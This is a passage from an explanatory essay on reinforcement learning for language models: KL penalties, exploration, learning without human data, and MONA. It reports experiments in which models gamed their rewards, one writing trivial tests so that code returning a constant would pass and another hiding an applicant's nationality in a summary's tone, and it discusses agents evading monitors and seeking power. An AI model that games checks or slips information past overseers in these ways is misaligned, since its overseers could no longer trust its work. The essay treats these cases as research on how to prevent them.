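$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy after i rounds is also the best policy under a penalty of β/i with the original reference. Ten rounds at β = 0.05 therefore allow as much change as one round at β = 0.005.

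In practice, results depend on how training approaches its target as well as on the target itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reducing the penalty with replacing the reference in training with a learned reward model. Reducing the penalty to β/i in round $i$ worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference worked better still. The suggested reason is that a recent reference keeps the model near answers that the reward model already judged accurately. Replacing the reference during training may therefore protect against some exploits without permanently holding the model near human text.

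The gains in *Scaling Up RL* are for single attempts, so they aren't evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for new abilities. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts they tried.

### Problems the starting model never solved

A cleaner test uses problems on which the starting model always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based such problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept exactly those robots whose tape contained a given sequence of colours.

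The 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training with a reward of 1 or 0 didn't help, because GRPO learns nothing when every answer fails. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. This produced some partly correct programs, but fewer than 1% passed every test. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

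The 12,800 failures do not prove that the starting model could never succeed, because its average success rate might have been one in 10,000. But after training, the model reliably did a task that had been out of reach in practice, which is hard to describe as refining an existing skill. The partial credit was essential, and served the same purpose as the milestones that guided DreamerV3 towards diamonds in Minecraft.

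Even with partial credit, full success stayed at zero on a harder family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could combine skills it had practised separately, solving 60% to 70% of some combined tasks that it had almost never solved before. It still solved almost none of the tasks with a new kind of motion, such as a ball that bounces in a perfectly repeating pattern.

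Other experiments find that models recombine what they know much more easily than they invent a new method. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and produced solutions with structures they had not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematics, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy from those in training, and models usually failed even to combine two practised skills.

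In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods their model knew. They gave it arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols, where the answer was either the result of several operations or the unknown starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations or undo them from the end. After training on longer problems, models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning never produced the missing method.

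This failure is striking because a person who understands the forward method would probably think of undoing the steps. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the training used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure came from the starting point and how much from the penalty.

Even if reinforcement learning could only recombine familiar steps, it might still make discoveries. The concepts grandmasters learned from AlphaZero often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways.

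The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may also come more from the reward than from pretraining. GRPO gives a correct answer the same credit whether it repeats a familiar solution or finds a new one. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) added a reward for answers that the model represents internally in an unusual way, and the disadvantage at large k disappeared. On the 2024 AIME, their model did as well with 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO with 256.

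Rewarding novelty could encourage answers that are varied but wrong. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the novelty bonus only to correct answers. It also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its average single-attempt accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 47.1% for GRPO, and its pass@16 was 73.2%, compared with 66.4%. Reliability and variety improved together, so training does not have to reduce variety.

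### Reversing the penalty

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that the usual penalty, KL(trained policy‖reference policy), keeps models close to familiar solutions. Their method, RAPO, uses KL(reference policy‖trained policy) instead and adds a reward for varied output. It also makes the reference policy's probabilities more even where answers receive little reward. A simpler version, RAPO-light, leaves out this last change.

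The table shows pass@1024, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter model. The hard problems are those the starting model failed in all 2,048 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Hard, 2024 | Hard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 64.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 74.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| RAPO-light | 68.8 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| RAPO | 80.9 | 71.4 | 35.0 | 47.9 |

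RAPO did best on the hard problems, but the model trained with the ordinary penalty also solved some, so that penalty did not make them unsolvable. The starting model scored zero partly because Deng and colleagues selected problems it had failed, and it might have solved a few in another 2,048 attempts. There were also very few hard problems. The overall scores imply at most six from 2024 and ten from 2025.

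RAPO-light did worse than the ordinary penalty on the 2024 competition and better on the 2025 one, so it is uncertain whether reversing the divergence helps. Deng and colleagues did not include a model trained without any penalty, which would have shown whether RAPO finds more than removing the penalty does.

### What a penalty protects

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, did include that comparison, and measured things that the reward left out. Their alternative penalty compares the trained policy with a mixture of itself and the reference:

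$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This penalty can never exceed ln(1/α), which is 0.22 nats per token at the paper's setting of α = 0.8. The ordinary penalty for always choosing a one-in-10,000 token is 9.2 nats.

They trained models on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence (the share of ten answers that agree with the most common one) and its accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages, and the mathematics scores allow four attempts.

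| Model and training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 41.0 | 48.9 | 10.2 |
| 3B, no penalty | 61.0 | 35.0 | 21.0 |
| 3B, ordinary penalty | 51.0 | 48.0 | 12.5 |
| 3B, bounded penalty | 60.0 | 46.5 | 13.2 |
| 7B, before training | 49.8 | 56.4 | 8.9 |
| 7B, no penalty | 72.4 | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| 7B, ordinary penalty | 60.2 | 57.6 | 9.5 |
| 7B, bounded penalty | 69.9 | 55.7 | 8.6 |

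Without a penalty, the smaller model gained 20 points in mathematics but lost about 14 on factual questions, and its calibration error doubled. The ordinary penalty prevented nearly all this damage but halved the gain in mathematics. The bounded penalty prevented most of the damage and kept most of the gain. Two other training algorithms gave similar results.

The checker scored the final mathematical answers, so the damage elsewhere did not come from errors in a reward model. Li and colleagues think the damage occurs because one reward for a whole answer reinforces every token in it, including faulty steps that preceded a correct result. The anchor preserved abilities that the reward did not measure, much as recordings of a dog kept a robot's energy use low.

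All the penalties in this comparison had β = 0.04, so a weaker ordinary penalty might also have struck a good balance. Higher scores on problems that people can already solve are an improvement, but they don't show that the model has discovered anything new.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can also keep a model's written reasoning close to human writing without restricting its choice of solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward favours natural writing, much as the style reward favours natural movement in simulated bodies.

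In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language stayed consistent during training when this reward was used and became less consistent when it was not. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. The loss may have been small because the reward depends on the language used and not on the ideas expressed. An original proof written in English would earn the full reward, whereas a KL penalty would also apply to the unlikely steps in its argument.

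### The proofs of autumn 2026

Most of the models in these experiments had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and their developers tested them on problems with known answers. Mathematical work from autumn 2026 tests more directly whether pretraining on human text limits what reinforcement learning can find.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do so would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The proof also has a formal version for the proof checker Lean, so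 it counts as a discovery rather than an argument that merely looks convincing.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes a second result, OpenAI's proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that could only repeat the prevailing view would have tried to prove something false.

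Pretraining on human text evidently does not confine a model to what people already know, but it could still limit what reinforcement learning finds in a weaker way. The pretrained model might have given each step of these proofs a reasonable probability, and later training might have made the whole sequence likely enough to find. Testing this would require giving the pretrained model the same problems and a comparable number of attempts.

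The public details mostly concern how OpenAI used its models. The Unique Games proof came out on the day OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. That model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. This suggests that people did little to steer the model, but it does not show what rewards or penalties shaped it. *DAPO* had complained in 2025 that OpenAI concealed key details of how it trained o1, an earlier reasoning model.

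Without those details, the proofs are not evidence for or against KL penalties. Suppose a successful attempt is 100,000 tokens long and the trained model diverges from its reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total. If a proof earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is β times the total divergence, the penalty is 0.1 at β = 0.0001 and 50 at β = 0.05. A model could find the proof almost as easily with the smaller penalty as with none, but the larger penalty would outweigh the reward unless the developers had updated the reference model during training.

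## Training systems meant to exceed people

The models that proved new theorems in autumn 2026 had first learned from human writing. Developers who hope to build much more capable systems disagree about how much human influence to keep. Some want agents to learn almost entirely from their own experience, while others would keep them close to human behaviour and accept that they will achieve less. A third proposal would let an agent do things no person would do, as long as a person can see beforehand why they should work.

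### Dropping human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can make an agent competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman at many of the important ones, because new theorems and technologies aren't in any human record.

Silver and Sutton think rewards can also limit an agent. If an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has followed it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton call such ratings prejudgement and want to replace them with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was good, but not from an expert who only read the recipe.

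One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is good evidence for grounded rewards but not for dropping human data, because it learned from the human proofs first.

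Silver and Sutton write that human-centred training leaves agents unable to go beyond existing human knowledge. Models pretrained on human text have since gone beyond it in mathematics, where a checker can replace the human rater. These results, from 2026, suggest that any ceiling comes more from the rater than from the text.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company's agent will have no pretraining and nothing to imitate, and will learn everything from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". Physics World quotes Silver telling an audience in Heidelberg that providing the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

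Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company aims to create superintelligence and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. A British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also backed the company. In its announcement, the fund cites Silver's earlier programs, from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, but no results from Ineffable itself.

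Three of the six "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar. In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaStar that learned without human games was weaker than StarCraft II's "Very Easy" opponent. Ineffable is therefore betting that better algorithms or training worlds can now provide the guidance that AlphaStar got from human games. The bet is more plausible because DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, although it received a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way.

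Sutton has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders believe the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, an agent that learns in a purpose-built world will still have much to learn outside it.

### Where the rewards would come from

Few tasks have anything like a proof checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (Paper Instruments, 2026) reports that most professional work cannot be checked automatically and that research on training agents has largely concentrated on tasks that can. The company trained a model on tasks that cannot be checked this way and improved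 its scores on six benchmarks by 4.1 points on average. But it had to shape a reward for each task, because quality often depended on judgement and taste. Such a reward again relies on human raters, which may limit how well the model can perform.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of grounded signals, such as cost, sales and energy use. But these signals are still proxies. For example, the traffic agent that Laidlaw and colleagues studied raised average vehicle speed, a grounded signal, by blocking the on-ramps.

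To correct such mistakes, Silver and Sutton would let people adjust the reward. A neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's satisfaction would retrain it over time. They suggest that human concern could change the reward of a paperclip-making agent before it consumed all the Earth's resources, though they admit this is not guaranteed. The correction works only if harm appears early and people can trace it to the agent. For example, a health adviser that lowered its user's resting heart rate with an unsuitable drug might get good ratings for years.

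They also accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents could become harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. But they note that real experiments take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. That delay would also slow the learning they hope for. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in three days, whereas a single drug trial can take years.

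### The safety case for imitation

Some researchers distrust very high reward in itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, when resources are limited, maximising a measure of only some things people value can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. They cite another result that reward-maximising policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. They also argue that an agent could make maximal long-term reward nearly certain only by gaining extensive control over anything that threatened it, including people.

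An imitator has no such incentive, because its training rewards it only for predicting what people do. Few people respond to a work assignment by trying to take control of whoever assigned it, so a good imitator should rarely do so either.

This argument is much stronger for pure imitation than for reinforcement learning with an anchor. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a billion times. A perfect imitator would take it just as rarely, but an agent with a limit of 1 nat on KL(trained policy‖reference policy) could take it about 6% of the time. If the reference policy is only a model of people, the agent may have even more freedom, as Cohen and colleagues' theorem about unprecedented events shows.

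Keeping an agent close to human behaviour limits how capable it can become, but the limit is above the level of an average person. An agent that imitates people can work faster than they do and run as thousands of copies at once. With a limit of 10 nats on its divergence from human behaviour, it could always produce work that a person would produce once in 22,000 attempts. For a good scientist, the best of 22,000 attempts might be extraordinary, but most tasks lack a reward that could reliably identify it.

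Farquhar and colleagues object to KL penalties for a different reason. The divergence isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise or how surprising people would find it. For example, a command that deletes a company's records could incur a small penalty because engineers type it every week, while a harmless joke in an unusual dialect could incur a large one.

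A model trained to predict people is not necessarily limited to human abilities, because predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Suppose an author multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product, followed by the primes. The author has done an easy calculation, but a model that reads from left to right must factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, a chemist can read a melting point off an instrument, while the model has to work it out. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore be superhuman in some respects.

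A model that predicts people well could have superhuman ability without showing it. Given the start of a chess game between two beginners, for example, it should continue with beginners' moves. But later reinforcement learning could draw on the hidden ability, and a KL penalty would limit only the change in behaviour. Existing imitators are often weaker than the people they copy, as Maia's strongest chess network is. Pure imitation still has the best safety case of these approaches, but that case rests on how the model behaves and not on any limit to what it can do.

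### Judging plans instead of behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues propose anchoring an agent to people's judgement of its plans. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), changes which rewards an action gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and the expected rewards that follow:

$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

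The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns to do so because the overseer approves of each step, and never because the plan turned out to earn a high reward.

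The forecast is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove. They object that it stops an agent from learning strategies that people undervalue. Farquhar and colleagues want it for the same reason, because some of those strategies will be exploits that people would fail to detect.

### The test-writing experiment

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true. It did not rate whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward equal to the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test ratings counted a tenth as much as the code reward.

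The model could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that all had the same answer, then writing code that always returned it. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones are both rated 0.9, and the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases, which removes the incentive to cheat but doesn't create one to write more thorough tests.

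The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that the model had not written, and MONA's code did better on them. Attempts to cheat occurred during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

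The setup was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can block a two-step exploit that the overseer's ratings miss, but weak evidence about plans with hundreds of steps.

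The forecast must also stay independent of real outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to grant the loans, and it was supposed to ignore nationality. When the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone.

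### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also gain approval by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

MONA can provably do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. An agent that chooses the action with the highest approval at every step will then do at least as well as the expert. It can take actions the expert would never have thought of, provided the expert would know how to continue from the result.

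Farquhar and colleagues say a move like Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Suppose an overseer estimates that an unusual move gives a 45% chance of winning and a familiar move gives 50%, when the unusual move's true chance is 55%. MONA would teach the agent to play the familiar move, regardless of how many games the unusual one would have won. A KL penalty would allow the unusual move if its advantage were large enough.

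The comparison reverses for new ideas that people can recognise as good once they see them. MONA does not penalise these ideas, while a KL penalty might suppress them because nobody had tried them before. An overseer can approve an unfamiliar plan that makes sense and reject an obvious trick, which weakens premise 4, that anchoring cannot separate exploits from superhuman strategies. But MONA still treats exploits and discoveries alike when the overseer cannot understand them, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents will not learn incomprehensible strategies, even very good ones.

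Some of those losses might be temporary. Grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its play, so overseers could also learn to approve ideas that once looked like blunders. But AlphaZero had been free to discover those moves, and developers who used MONA everywhere would have fewer such examples to learn from.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended that developers first try better monitoring and correct the reward whenever they noticed an exploit. But they warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it. They would reconsider if models seemed capable of copying themselves, or if a developer could not tolerate even rare failures that the monitor might miss.

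### Four tasks and the anchors they need

The right approach depends on whether anyone can check the reward and whether people must cooperate with the agent or understand it. The table applies each position's arguments to four tasks.

| Task | Can anyone check the reward? | Must people cooperate or understand? | Learn from experience | Stay near people | Judge plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | No | Reward from a proof checker, no anchor | Penalty for departing from human mathematics | Mathematicians rate each step |
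| Hanabi with a human partner | Yes | Yes | Practice with real people | Penalty for departing from human play | An expert rates each hint |
| Robot in a warehouse | Partly | Yes | Reward for deliveries, energy use and workers' reports | Recordings of human movement | A supervisor rates routes and tasks |
| Long-term policy advice | Not in time | Yes | Reward from measured results | Imitation of expert advice | A panel forecasts each proposal's effects |

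For proofs, learning from the checker is clearly the best choice, because it accepts or rejects each step on validity alone, however persuasive or strange the step looks. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA is most valuable when people can't evaluate outcomes reliably, so it has little to offer here. It could also rule out a construction that no mathematician would have supported in advance. Human text is still useful as a starting point, as it was for AlphaProof. People must also confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, because the checker will reward a correct proof of the wrong statement.

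Hanabi has an exact score, but the score depends on the partner. Silver and Sutton count people as part of the environment, so an agent following their approach could learn by playing with people instead of relying on self-play. But if a game took ten minutes, 100,000 games would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Using existing recordings of human games is far faster, so it makes sense to build an anchor or a practice partner from them. Where recordings are scarce, off-belief learning is a good alternative.

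MONA might also prevent private codes in Hanabi, because points scored later would no longer reinforce an earlier hint, and an expert would presumably approve only hints that a person could interpret. Unlike off-belief learning, MONA could teach the finesse, since experts already know it. But experts would have to rate many hints, or train a model to rate them.

A warehouse robot needs different anchors for different decisions. A supervisor can judge whether it should carry a heavy load past a busy doorway, but can't approve joint movements that change 30 times a second. Recordings of human movement are better suited to the joints, because they discourage violent motions and help nearby workers anticipate what the robot will do. The rest of the reward can come from deliveries, breakages and energy use. In a fenced-off area where nobody needs to predict the robot's movements, its owner could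 relax the anchor to human movement and let the robot move in ways people can't.

Policy advice is the hardest case. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to limit global warming could earn reward based on measured carbon dioxide levels. But those levels respond slowly and depend on many other things, and a deep recession would also reduce emissions. A pension reform might take 30 years to produce a single result. Training an agent to imitate today's experts avoids the wait but preserves their mistakes. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms.

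MONA suits this task better because governments already have to judge proposals before the results are known. But an adviser mainly produces arguments, so the agent can win approval by arguing more persuasively for a worse policy instead of proposing a better one. MONA does not prevent this kind of single-step exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could delegate forecasts to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Either might be harder to fool than one official, but traders could correctly predict that a proposal would score well without noticing that it would do so for the wrong reasons. A government would therefore need forecasts of several outcomes, including some that the agent's reward leaves out.

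The loss of strategies that people can't understand matters less for policy advice than for Go. A Go program can win with a move that nobody understands, but a legislature is unlikely to pass a reform that nobody can explain, especially when the adviser's record will take decades to assess.
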